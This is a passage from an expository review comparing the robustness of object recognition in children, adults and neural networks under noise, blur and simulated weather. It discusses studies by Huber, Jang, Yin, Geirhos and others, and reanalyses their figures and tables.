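In the Virginia tests, rain and darkness removed the contrast drivers needed to recognise pedestrians from further away. The pedestrians were large enough to recognise. At 60 metres, a person of their height still takes up 1.6 degrees, almost ten times the height of the smallest letters the drivers had to read to pass the eye test. In clear weather, drivers noticed objects from three times that distance.

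The claim that human recognition is robust is therefore fairly well supported for objects close enough and bright enough to notice. Drivers in torrential rain at night could usually tell what something was almost as soon as they saw it. But the claim does not extend to noticing objects in time or judging speed. The distance at which drivers noticed objects fell by about two thirds, and in thick fog people can misjudge speed by a third or more, even when the road just in front of them is clear.

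## Children aged four to fifteen: does robustness come from years of exposure?

Adults have spent decades looking at things through rain, dirty windows and leaves. If this experience makes their recognition robust, young children's accuracy should fall much faster than adults' as an image gets worse. If robustness comes mainly from the way the visual system represents objects, children should have it early. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023; preprint 2022) tested these hypotheses on schoolchildren and remains the most detailed comparison of children, adults and networks on distorted photographs.

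### The experiment in Bern

Huber and colleagues collected 23,474 answers from nine adults and 146 children aged 4 to 15. The children came from 17 schools in Bern, Switzerland. Forty-eight of them saw photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, 46 saw eidolon distortions, and 52 did a test of shape and texture. Each of the three experiments had only three adults.

The task was an easier version of the Tübingen one. A photograph appeared for 300 milliseconds instead of 200, followed by a noise mask for another 300. The child then pointed to one of 16 small pictures on a laminated sheet, with no time limit. Children played a spy, a detective, a scientist or a safari guide in training, and could stop after any block of 20 photographs. The study did not test the effects of weather, but to explain why some photographs looked odd, the experimenters told the children that somebody had spilled salt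 and pepper on them or left them out in the rain.

Both distortions had four levels, including none. Huber and colleagues added noise by turning 0%, 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels black or white.

The adults' results partly fill a gap in the 2018 Tübingen study, which did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise. With 20% of the pixels changed, adults in Bern got 72% right. A Tübingen network trained on every other kind of image in that study got 14% at the same noise level. The Tübingen photographs also had low contrast, however, and Huber and colleagues favoured people by using only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. Neither difference is likely to explain a gap of 58 percentage points.

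### How much accuracy children keep

Four- to six-year-olds got only 71% of the undistorted photographs right in the noise experiment, compared with 96% for adults. They recognised aeroplanes nearly as well as adults did, but across the noise and eidolon experiments they recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. Children of this age may not know some of the categories well enough.

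Huber and colleagues therefore divided each group's accuracy on distorted photographs by its accuracy on undistorted ones:

share of accuracy kept = accuracy on distorted photographs / accuracy on undistorted photographs

Suppose an adult knows all 16 categories and a child knows 12, and a distortion stops each of them from recognising half of the objects they know. Leaving out lucky guesses, the adult's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% and the child's from 75% to 37.5%. The adult loses more percentage points, but each keeps half of their original accuracy, so they are equally robust.

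The table gives results for undistorted photographs and for the strongest level of each distortion. The ResNeXt network was trained on the standard 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the SWAG network on 3.6 billion images.

| Observer | Noise: none → strongest | Share kept | Eidolon: none → strongest | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 71% → 31% | 43% | 77% → 29% | 38% |
| Ages 7–9 | 91% → 45% | 50% | 91% → 43% | 47% |
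| Ages 10–12 | 93% → 46% | 49% | 94% → 45% | 48% |
| Ages 13–15 | 94% → 51% | 54% | 96% → 53% | 55% |
| Adults | 96% → 53% | 55% | 99% → 55% | 55% |
| ResNeXt | 99% → 8% | 8% | 99% → 26% | 27% |
| SWAG | 100% → 76% | 76% | 100% → 23% | 23% |

The youngest children kept far more of their accuracy than ResNeXt did. On the strongest eidolon distortion they gave more correct answers than SWAG, although SWAG had recognised every undistorted photograph.

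Huber and colleagues describe the youngest group's robustness as essentially adult-like for noise and very nearly so for eidolons. That is fair for moderate noise, where these children kept 82% of their accuracy and adults kept 75%, but too generous for the strongest distortions, where the share the children kept was 12 percentage points lower than adults' on noise and 17 lower on eidolons. Dividing accuracy on distorted photographs by accuracy on undistorted ones also overstates the robustness of weak observers, because someone who guesses at random averages 6.25% on both and so appears perfectly robust. Subtracting 6.25 percentage points from every score before dividing widens the gaps slightly, to 14 and 20 points.

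Each experiment included only three adults, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. The published margins of error are also too narrow. For the youngest group's score of 31% on the strongest noise, the paper reports a margin of 2.4 percentage points, but its own formula gives 5.1. Even with the wider margin, these children clearly outperformed ResNeXt.

Children therefore have most of an adult's robustness by about age five, and they seem to gain the rest by their early teens. This rules out the simplest version of the exposure hypothesis, under which young children would do about as badly as the older networks.

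### Counting what a child has seen

A five-year-old has already seen a great deal, so Huber and colleagues estimated how much. Children in the youngest group were 5.13 years old on average and had been awake for about 99.4 million seconds. The eyes take in most of their information during fixations, the short pauses between eye movements. Children of that age make about 2.56 fixations a second when they look at a picture, which gives

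99.4 million seconds × 2.56 fixations per second ≈ 254 million fixations

Successive fixations often land on the same toy or wall, so it isn't obvious that each should count as a new image. Huber and colleagues used four counting rules. The last column of the table compares the adolescents with SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion images, each presented twice, for a total of 7.2 billion presentations.

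| A new image | Ages 4–6 | Ages 13–15 | SWAG's presentations for each image an adolescent has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| at every fixation | 254 million | 779 million | 9 |
| about every second | 85 million | 259 million | 28 |
| about every eight seconds | 11 million | 32 million | 222 |
| every minute | 4 million | 13 million | 554 |

The last row contains a mistake. Huber and colleagues divided the number of fixations by 60, but a five-year-old makes about 150 fixations a minute. At one image a minute, the youngest group would have seen only 1.7 million images and the adolescents 4.5 million. The correction strengthens their argument, because it means children have seen even fewer images.

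Huber and colleagues chose adolescents for the comparison because their accuracy was close to SWAG's. Averaged over the two stronger levels of both distortions, the adolescents got 64.2% right and SWAG 65.9%. SWAG needed at least nine times as much input to reach that accuracy. But SWAG was far better than the adolescents on noise and far worse on eidolons, so there is no single figure for how much training a network needs to be as robust as a 14-year-old.

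The rule for counting the images a child has seen matters much more for BiT-M, a network trained on 14 million photographs. Its average accuracy on the same test was 51%, between the 43% of the youngest group and the 56% of the seven- to nine-year-olds, which would put it at about the level of a seven-year-old. At one new image every eight seconds, a seven-year-old has seen about 14 million images, as many as BiT-M. If the rate is one per second, the total is more than 100 million, and the network reached the same accuracy with far fewer images than the child.

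Counting repeated presentations changes the result again. BiT-M's training went through its photographs 30 times, for a total of 420 million presentations. That is about four times what the child has seen at one image a second, but only slightly more than the child's total number of fixations. Huber and colleagues plotted the data both ways and called the calculation a rough estimate. They concluded that human robustness needs less data whichever measure is used. This holds for SWAG, but for BiT-M it depends on the measure.

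The two older networks, ResNeXt and VGG-19, had received 115 million and 95 million image presentations, close to the 85 million images the youngest group would have seen at one a second. On the distorted photographs, the children were 15 percentage points more accurate than ResNeXt and 30 points more accurate than VGG-19. But the networks were shown the same 1.3 million photographs repeatedly, while a child sees new things every day.

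Huber and colleagues also found that robustness hardly improves after age nine, and took this as a sign that more experience does not necessarily make people more robust. But learning usually slows as experience accumulates, and each doubling of experience takes longer than the last. From the youngest group to the adults, the number of fixations doubles three times, and the average share of accuracy kept on the stronger distortions rises from 59% to 69%, or about 3 percentage points per doubling. Between BiT-M and SWAG, each doubling of presentations also added 3 to 4 points. Two networks of different design and a handful of adults can't establish a trend, but these figures don't show that people gain less from extra experience than networks do.

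### A cat with the skin of an elephant

If children reached their robustness by a different route from adults, they might rely on different features of an image. Huber and colleagues tested this with photographs that an earlier Tübingen study had altered by computer, so that the shape of one object carried the surface texture of another. One example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Both "cat" and "elephant" count as correct, and the answer indicates which feature the observer followed:

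shape bias = answers that follow the shape / (answers that follow the shape + answers that follow the texture)

If a child answers 70 of 100 such pictures by shape, 10 by texture and 20 with something else, the shape bias is 70/80, or about 0.88.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 0.88 |
| Ages 7–9 | 0.91 |
| Ages 10–12 | 0.94 |
| Ages 13–15 | 0.93 |
| Adults | 0.97 |
| VGG-19 | 0.08 |
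| ResNeXt | 0.26 |
| BiT-M | 0.57 |
| SWAG | 0.45 or 0.35 |

The paper's shape and texture shares for SWAG add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong, which leaves two possible values.

Four- to six-year-olds already relied on shape almost as much as adults did. The small rise with age may be partly due to less guessing, because a random guess is as likely to match the texture as the shape, which pulls the shape-bias score towards 0.5. Huber and colleagues found no sign that children change their strategy as they grow up.

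A preference for shape probably helps with noise, which ruins fine texture before large outlines. But it can't fully explain robustness, because SWAG was the most robust network on noise despite having a lower shape bias than BiT-M. The preference need not be innate. Huber and colleagues cite research in which children shift from local features to overall shape during their first two years, long before they could take part in this experiment.

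The children also made mistakes on many of the same noisy photographs as adults. Error consistency (κ) averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks. Part of this difference comes from the networks' poor accuracy, which limits how high κ can go. For adults and VGG-19 on the strongest noise, κ cannot exceed 0.13. The agreement between children and adults does not have this problem and is good evidence that both recognise objects in much the same way.

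### Experience that the count leaves out

Experience could play a large role even though children are robust by the age of five, because the number of images they have seen doesn't measure the quality of those images. Unlike a network trained on photographs from the web, children walk around objects, pick them up, watch them move in and out of shadow, and choose where to look.

Head-mounted cameras have shown that toddlers see only a few examples of each category, but see those few very often. Huber and colleagues leave open whether this hinders or helps learning. Seeing one cup many times, in different light and sometimes half hidden by a hand, might teach a child more about how an image can change than seeing single photographs of many cups.

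Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) also say the great variety in children's visual experience may explain their robustness. The order of the images may matter too. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) reports benefits for networks trained on a sequence modelled on human development.

Huber and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have favoured brains that learn robust recognition from little input, because animals had to find food and avoid predators in darkness, snow, rain and fog without first gathering billions of images. They also raise the possibility that the brain creates extra training material by recombining memories in dreams and imagination. Either idea would allow a child's recognition to be robust after a few years, with experience still playing a part, but their experiment tests neither.

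### Younger children and infants

Huber and colleagues did not test anyone under four, because younger children would have needed a different task from the adults. They admit that four is already quite old for research on development.

Vlad Ayzenberg of Temple University and researchers from Emory University have since tested children one year younger. In *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), they found that three-year-olds could identify objects shown for only 100 milliseconds, with a mask before and after, even when the picture contained little detail. According to Temple University (2025), only models with more visual experience than a person could ever have did better than the three- to five-year-olds. The study supports the finding from Bern with younger children and a shorter viewing time, though it did not test the effects of weather either.

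Other researchers put the end of this development much later. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites evidence that recognition in clutter, noise or unusual lighting does not reach the adult level until at least the age of ten. The Bern results fit both accounts, because five-year-olds are robust compared with networks but less robust than adults. Even at ten to twelve, the share of their accuracy that children kept on the strongest distortions was 6 to 7 percentage points below the adult share.

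The earliest evidence comes from brain scans. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026), researchers recorded the brain activity of two-month-olds as they looked at pictures, and could predict a picture's category from that activity. According to Henry's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old*, 130 infants took part, 65 of them came back at nine months, and the pictures came from 12 categories, such as animals and trees.

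A two-month-old has been awake for about 2.5 million seconds, based on the first-year average of 11.5 waking hours a day. That is a fortieth of a five-year-old's total. The visual system evidently sorts objects to some extent after very little experience, but this doesn't show that an infant could recognise those objects behind noise or snow. Ayzenberg and Behrmann's review of this research, *Development of visual object recognition*, attributes the rapid progress of the first year to both biology and the particular experience infants have.

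### People who gained sight late

Children who could not see for their first years offer a more direct test, because they have an older child's brain but little visual experience. Much of the research on them comes from Project Prakash, which treats children in India born blind from curable conditions such as cataracts. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* reports that the project has operated on more than 400 children.

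The findings are mixed. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* cites a case study in which long blindness left a person with difficulty perceiving complex three-dimensional forms, and a Project Prakash study in which children experienced certain visual illusions immediately after surgery. Some of the processing behind these illusions must therefore develop without visual experience, which researchers had commonly believed was necessary to see them.

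Early visual experience still matters. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, describes 14 premature babies who wore eye covers for seven days during light treatment. Afterwards, they showed less preference for face-like patterns than before. People who had cataracts removed at two to six months of age later had trouble telling some faces apart.

These results don't measure how much exposure robustness requires. May, Arach and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, note that even a brief period without sight can alter the development of the visual system. If a child did badly on noisy photographs after surgery, the cause might be lack of practice or a lasting change in the brain. Success soon after surgery would be more informative because it would show that robustness needs little visual experience. None of these studies reports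 such a test with noise, blur or simulated snow.

### People raised without snow

No published study appears to compare people who grew up with snow to people who grew up without it. The children in Bern cannot provide that comparison, because Bern has snow most winters.

Researchers could fairly easily compare adults from a snowy country with adults who have never seen snow fall. They could show both groups photographs with simulated snow and, as a control, photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which is about equally unfamiliar to both. If experience of snow itself matters, the groups should differ on snow but not on the noise. Films and photographs would complicate the comparison, since nearly all adults have seen pictures of snow.

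Equal scores would also not rule out a role for experience, because someone from a country without snow has still seen heavy rain, blowing leaves and swarms of insects, and that may be enough. To find out whether such general experience matters, researchers would have to test children much younger than four. A task in a current project at Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* might suit children that young, because the child hears the name of an object and picks it out from a few pictures. The project already tests silhouettes, and researchers could add photographs with falling snow.

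## Networks trained on noise, blur and weather

Researchers can choose every image that a network learns from, whereas they cannot raise a child without rain or clutter to see how this affects recognition. In the 2018 Tübingen experiments, networks that had learned to handle one distortion usually failed on a new one. Later studies found that some other mixtures of training images also improved recognition under distortions that were absent from training.

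### People and networks in two kinds of noise

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, compared 20 people with eight ImageNet-trained networks, among them AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The test used 800 grey photographs from 16 categories, and people saw each one for 200 milliseconds. The researchers mixed every photograph with noise:

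test image = w × photograph + (1 − w) × noise

This is the fog equation with noise in place of the airlight. The image is the clean photograph at w = 1 and only noise at w = 0.

The study used two types of noise. Pixel noise gives every pixel a random brightness, independent of its neighbours'. Spatially correlated noise looks like clouds because neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, much as in ImageNet-C's patchy fog. The table shows the value of w at which observers got half the photographs right, so a lower number means better recognition.

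| Observer | Pixel noise | Cloud-like noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Networks (average of eight) | 0.535 | 0.446 |

In pixel noise, the networks needed about twice as much of the photograph as people did. People did better in pixel noise than in the other type of noise, but seven of the eight networks did worse. This reversal is more informative than the size of the gap. Jang and colleagues did not make the two noises equally strong, but that can't explain why the order differed between people and most of the networks.

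Pixel noise ought to be the easier one, because averaging over neighbouring pixels removes most of it. At the human threshold of 0.255, a black area and a white area of the photograph still differ by 65 brightness levels out of 255, and the noise shifts a typical pixel by about 32. The average of a 5 × 5 square contains 25 independent errors, which partly cancel, so the typical error falls by a factor of √25:

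32 / 5 ≈ 6 brightness levels

Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise but preserves the difference of 65 levels between the two areas, so the difference stands out clearly. Averaging does much less against cloud-like noise, which makes neighbouring pixels too bright or too dark together. People's results fit an observer who averages in this way. The networks had layers that could have combined neighbouring pixels like this, but they did not learn to do so because the clean photographs they were trained on had no noise to remove.

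### Training on clean and noisy photographs together

Jang and colleagues then continued training VGG-19 on 20,800 photographs of the 16 categories. When they used a single noise level, the network improved on noisy images but got worse on clean ones. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy photographs solved this problem, and worked best when the noisy images had a w of 0.2. At 0.1, too little of the object remained for the network to learn well.

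The final version was trained on clean photographs and on both types of noise, with w ranging from 0.2 to 0.99. Its threshold was lower than that of any of the 20 people in both types of noise, and like them it did better in pixel noise. Specialist networks from Tübingen had already outperformed people on the distortions they were trained on. Jang and colleagues then asked whether the same photographs were difficult for the trained network and for people.

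In a second experiment, 20 other people watched each of the 800 objects emerge from pixel noise. The value of w rose by 0.025 every 400 milliseconds until the observer stopped the display and named the object. Observers earned more money for early correct answers. This gave a human threshold for every photograph. The human thresholds correlated at 0.24 with those of a VGG-19 given extra training on clean photographs, and at 0.53 with those of the noise-trained network.

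The thresholds of two randomly chosen halves of the human group correlated at 0.94. This makes the network look further from human than it is, because an average of ten people is much steadier than one person. If r is the correlation between two individuals, the usual formula for averages of ten gives

0.94 = 10r / (1 + 9r), so r ≈ 0.61

By the same reasoning, one person's thresholds would correlate with the average of the other 19 at about 0.77. The noise-trained network's correlation of 0.53 was still lower than an ordinary observer's, but it was more than halfway from 0.24 to 0.77.

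Jang and colleagues also examined where in the network the improvement arose. In the ordinary VGG-19, each layer tended to amplify the noise from the layer before. In the noise-trained network, the first three layers hardly differed from the ordinary ones, but from the fourth layer on, the effect of pixel noise shrank with each layer, while the effect of cloud-like noise hardly shrank. Later layers combine information from larger areas of the image, so the reduction in pixel noise would be expected if the network had learned to average it out.

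Training on pixel noise alone did not help with cloud-like noise, or vice versa. Pixel-noise training did help with salt-and-pepper noise, whereas the Tübingen network trained on uniform noise had scored no better than chance on it. Several differences in training could explain this. Jang and colleagues started with a network that already recognised ordinary photographs and kept clean photographs in the training mixture, while the Tübingen network learned from scratch on only grey, noisy, low-contrast images. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

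### Vehicles in real bad weather

The same paper contains a rare test of whether artificial noise prepares a network for real weather. Jang and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with equal shares of clean photographs, pixel noise and cloud-like noise. They then searched the web for photographs of eight types of vehicle, including jeeps, minivans, motor scooters and lorries. Three people rated the photographs, and the final set had 102 taken in bad weather and 102 clear ones.

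The ordinary and noise-trained networks were equally accurate on the clear photographs. On the bad-weather photographs, the noise-trained network was more accurate, and the difference was statistically significant (χ² = 10.29, p = 0.0013). If Jang and colleagues used the standard test for comparing two percentages, the gap was roughly 20 percentage points. The advantage was significant only for photographs that the raters had judged moderately or very noisy.

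This is good evidence of transfer, since Jang and colleagues had added no snow or rain to the training photographs. Extra training is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have helped with the clear photographs too. But there were only 102 photographs, about 13 per type of vehicle, and the paper does not give separate results for rain, snow and fog. The researchers also did not test people on these photographs, so we can't compare the network's accuracy with that of humans.

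They suggest that the training worked because real noise, such as smoke, snowflakes or smudges on a window, lets some of the background through and adds a pattern of its own, as the mixing formula does with artificial noise.

### Blur, noise and simulated weather compared

One way to help a network recognise objects in snow is to train it on images of snow. Tong's group at Vanderbilt University tested this idea in *Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026), which has so far appeared only as a conference abstract. The group trained versions of AlexNet and VGG-19 on blur, on Gaussian noise, on uniform noise, or on simulated snow, fog and rain. They measured how much blur and noise each network could tolerate and compared the results with those of 20 people per condition.

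Blur training gave the broadest improvement, helping with both blur and noise. Noise training helped a great deal with noise and a little with blur. Weather training helped noticeably less. Compared with standard networks, each kind of training increased the overlap between the images that were hard for the networks and those that were hard for people, and noise training produced the greatest overlap.

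Parde and colleagues think the weather images were too mild. Networks trained on mild noise were about as weak as the weather-trained ones, which supports this explanation. A direct test would use much heavier snow, but the abstract doesn't report one. It also gives no accuracy figures. AlexNet and VGG-19 date from 2012 and 2014, so the ranking may not hold for newer designs.

The abstract reports no test on weather images. The test used blur and noise, which favored networks trained on blur and noise, and networks trained on weather might have done better in a test of snow. The finding is that simulated weather is poor general training, but it may still be useful training for recognition in weather.

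A small study of traffic signs complicates the idea that harsher training is better. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained a simple network to tell apart 14 types of sign in images only 32 pixels wide. A second program, which had learned what bad weather does to such images, added snow or rain to the training signs at severity 2 or severity 5. In the heaviest snow, networks that had trained at severity 5 were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than those that had trained at severity 2. In the heaviest rain, the milder training was clearly better:

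| Training | Correct in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Clear signs only | 57.9% |
| Random rain, severity 5 | 59.2% |
| Random rain, severity 2 | 66.1% |
| Rain chosen to mislead the network, severity 5 | 62.8% |
| Rain chosen to mislead the network, severity 2 | 70.2% |

Perhaps the heaviest rain hid so much of these tiny signs that little was left to learn from. Jang and colleagues had the same problem when w was 0.1. Training on severely damaged images seems to help until the object can no longer be seen, and when that happens depends on the type of damage and the size of the image.

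Whether training on blur helps with noise is also in dispute. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers briefly retrained a vision transformer on 10,000 photographs with either blur or Gaussian noise. Training on one type of distortion improved recognition under the other little or not at all, but did not harm it. Ten thousand photographs may be too few to change how a large model recognises objects, so this result does not refute the one from Vanderbilt, but it does make the general benefit of blur training less certain.

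### Why noise training can make fog worse

Training on one corruption can also worsen performance on another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained much of this by the scale of detail each corruption disturbs. An image can be treated as a sum of striped patterns, in which broad stripes (low frequencies) form the large light and dark areas and fine stripes (high frequencies) form fur, grain and sharp edges.

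Most of the energy in a natural photograph is in its coarse patterns, the large areas of light and dark. Noise is spread evenly across all scales, so it does the most damage to fine detail, where the photograph's own signal is weak. A network trained on noise therefore learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the coarse patterns, which are what fog and low contrast mainly change.

Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise and tested it on corruptions from ImageNet-C. The last column of the table shows results for a network trained with AutoAugment, an automatically selected mixture of image changes. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from this mixture because the test included them.

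| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |

Training on noise raised accuracy in noise by 25 percentage points but lowered it in fog by 10. Yin and colleagues left snow out of this test for technical reasons but included it in a second one, which used tiny photographs in ten classes. There, noise training raised accuracy in snow from 85% to 88% and lowered it in fog from 90% to 72%. The effect of noise training therefore depends on the type of weather. Simulated snow is a little like noise because it contains many small specks, while fog acts like a loss of contrast.

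To check the explanation, Yin and colleagues added stripes of one width at a time to the test photographs. The noise-trained network tolerated fine stripes much better than the ordinary network did, but it tolerated the broadest stripes less well. They also trained networks on photographs with either the coarse or the fine detail filtered out. A network given only fine detail that is nearly invisible to people still classified half the ImageNet photographs correctly. Ordinary networks can evidently use information that people hardly see, which would help explain why a little noise harms them so much.

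The frequency account works less well for coarse-grained damage than for fine-grained damage. If noise training protects against fine-grained damage, training on coarse-grained noise should protect against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise" with the same mixture of stripe widths as simulated fog, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They argue that a network can do without fine detail but not without the large light and dark areas, which contain most of what identifies the object. Fog also has a structure that random stripes of the same widths do not reproduce.

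AutoAugment, however, improved accuracy on both noise and fog, probably because its image changes were more varied. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that a training mixture with added stripes of many widths made a network much less sensitive to stripes of every width.

Jang and colleagues' mixture included cloud-like noise as well as pixel noise, but the fog-noise experiment suggests that this may not have helped in fog. The improvement on photographs of vehicles in real weather could have come mainly from snow and rain, and only separate scores for each type of weather would show whether it did.

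### Photographs repainted as artworks

An earlier attempt at general robustness changed the texture of training images instead of adding noise or blur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Surface texture is an unreliable clue in the resulting collection, Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training and 96% for people.

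This network did better than an ordinary one on almost all the Tübingen distortions the researchers tested, although it had trained on none of them. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings have many sharp edges. Geirhos and colleagues proposed reliance on shape as a "compellingly simple explanation" of human robustness.

The ImageNet-C results, in the paper's appendix, are less simple. The table gives corruption errors, so lower is better.

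| Training photographs | All 15 corruptions | Snow | Frost | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 77.8 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| Repainted | 77.3 | 71.8 | 74.4 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary and repainted | 69.3 | 68.0 | 70.6 | 64.7 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 73.8 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 66.2 |

The network trained only on repainted photographs relied strongly on shape but was no more robust on average than the ordinary one. The improvement came from training on both collections together, which suggests that variety in the training images mattered at least as much as shape. Training on the mixture reduced errors in simulated snow from about 68% to 59% but hardly changed them in fog.

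The effect also wears off if the network is then trained on ordinary photographs. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), another group did this with a network that had trained on repainted photographs, and it went back to following texture in about 80% of cases. Even so, Stylized-ImageNet was an early sign that a network could become more robust to snow without training on snow.

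### Training that imitates a child's eyesight

Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world. Lu and colleagues asked whether this poor start could be an advantage. They collected measurements of how human eyesight develops from birth to age 25 and altered their training photographs to match. In the main version of this "developmental visual diet", each pass through the photographs represented two months of life, so the 25 years took up 150 of the 300 passes.

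The program blurs each photograph to match eyesight at that age. For an image 224 pixels wide, 20/600 eyesight corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and normal adult eyesight (20/20) to a hardly visible blur of 0.3 pixels. The program also mixes the colour photograph with a grey copy, using a larger share of colour as age increases.

To imitate poor contrast vision, it breaks the photograph into striped patterns and deletes all those below a threshold:

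threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest pattern in the photograph, t is the age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age as a fraction of its peak. In the main version, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. If C is close to 0 at birth, the program deletes every pattern with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power, and it deletes nothing once C reaches 1.

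Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in this way on 1.5 million photographs. Its shape bias was 0.83, compared with 0.34 for the same network after ordinary training, and its accuracy on clear photographs was 4.3 percentage points lower. A version whose simulated age increased by four months per pass had a shape bias of 0.70 and was 2 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network, so a human-like preference for shape need not reduce accuracy.

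Lu and colleagues then tested the main version on 16 types of damage, including simulated snow, rain, drizzle and an icy window. At high severities, it got about twice as many images right as the ordinary network in noise, blur and weather, though its accuracy could still be low. It had never trained on snow or rain, so its gain in weather is another case of transfer. They had human results only for blur, where the network's accuracy on objects and faces fell roughly as it did for 20 people.

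Lu and colleagues found that contrast mattered most. Imitating only the development of contrast vision helped the network with most types of damage, while imitating only the development of sharpness helped with some kinds of blur but hardly at all with noise or weather. The sharpness result conflicts with the Vanderbilt finding that blur training carries over to noise, although the schedules differ. The infant schedule reduces blur over the course of training, and the network may lose what it learned from blur while it trains on sharp photographs. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), which also moves from blurred to sharp images, reports fewer errors on most of 15 types of corruption.

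The order of the images also mattered, since a network that saw the same alterations in random order ended up with a lower shape bias. Lu and colleagues don't report a robustness test for that network, so the order may matter less for recognition in snow than for shape bias.

If human development works in a similar way, it offers an answer to the confetti puzzle. Children in snowy and hot countries alike start with poor eyesight, and might learn from it to rely on large, high-contrast shapes that remain visible through many kinds of damage to an image. Training a network can show that such learning is possible, but not that children learn this way.

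### Leaving out one corruption at a time

The strongest evidence that robustness does not transfer came from the Tübingen networks that trained on eight types of image and failed on a ninth. Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their tiny photographs in ten classes and got almost the opposite result. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained networks on the other 12 and tested them on the one left out. In this table, impulse noise is a form of salt-and-pepper noise, and shot noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light.

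| Corruption left out | Ordinary training | Trained on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54% | 90% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 85% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 93% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 94% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 90% |
| Fog | 90% | 91% |
| Changed brightness | 95% | 94% |

Accuracy rose for 12 of the 13 corruptions. The result for impulse noise is the most striking, because the corresponding Tübingen network got only 14% right. Yin and colleagues put these results in an appendix. In their conclusion they still cited the Tübingen study and wrote that training on various corruptions "often will not transfer well".

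Their test was easier in some ways. It included several similar noises and blurs, so a network that hadn't trained on one of them had usually trained on something like it. The damage was also milder. An ordinary network got 54% right in impulse noise, where guessing would get 10%, whereas the ordinary Tübingen network did no better than guessing in either of its noises. Transfer may be much easier when the network can already recognise some of the damaged images.

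A training method that works on one set of corruptions may not work on another. AugMix, a popular method that combines several ordinary image changes, had greatly improved results on the standard corruption tests. But Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that it made their traffic-sign network worse. In the heaviest rain, the network classified 30% of signs correctly after training with AugMix, compared with 58% after training on clear signs alone. The researchers had left out a part of the original method that rewards consistent answers, which may explain some of the failure.

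Training on some distortions can therefore improve recognition under others, and the Tübingen results are evidence against this only for the narrow training that those networks had. Training transfers best when it includes clean photographs and many types of damage, and when the damage leaves enough of the object to learn from. It can fail, or even do harm, when a new corruption affects the features that the network has learned to depend on, as fog does after noise training. How alike two corruptions look to a person is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other.

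## Models trained on billions of web images: has the gap closed?

The training experiments described so far mostly used about a million photographs or fewer. By 2021, researchers could test models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models, old and new, with 90 people. Some of the new models recognised distorted photographs about as well as people, or better, without special training on the test distortions.

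The test had 17 sets of altered images and 85,120 human trials. Twelve sets came from the 2018 Tübingen experiments. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted as artworks, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Each image again appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. This time several people saw the same images, so the researchers could compare people's errors with the models' errors on each image.

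The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including low contrast, uniform noise, rotation and all three eidolon distortions. People were still more accurate on blur, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Averaged over all 17, a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images did better than people. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million, did better by a wide margin.

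### Why the newer models did better

The models differed in design, training method and amount of data, and Geirhos and colleagues found that the amount of data had the biggest effect. Networks of a standard design trained on 14 million images or more did better than a small vision transformer, a more powerful design, trained on one million.

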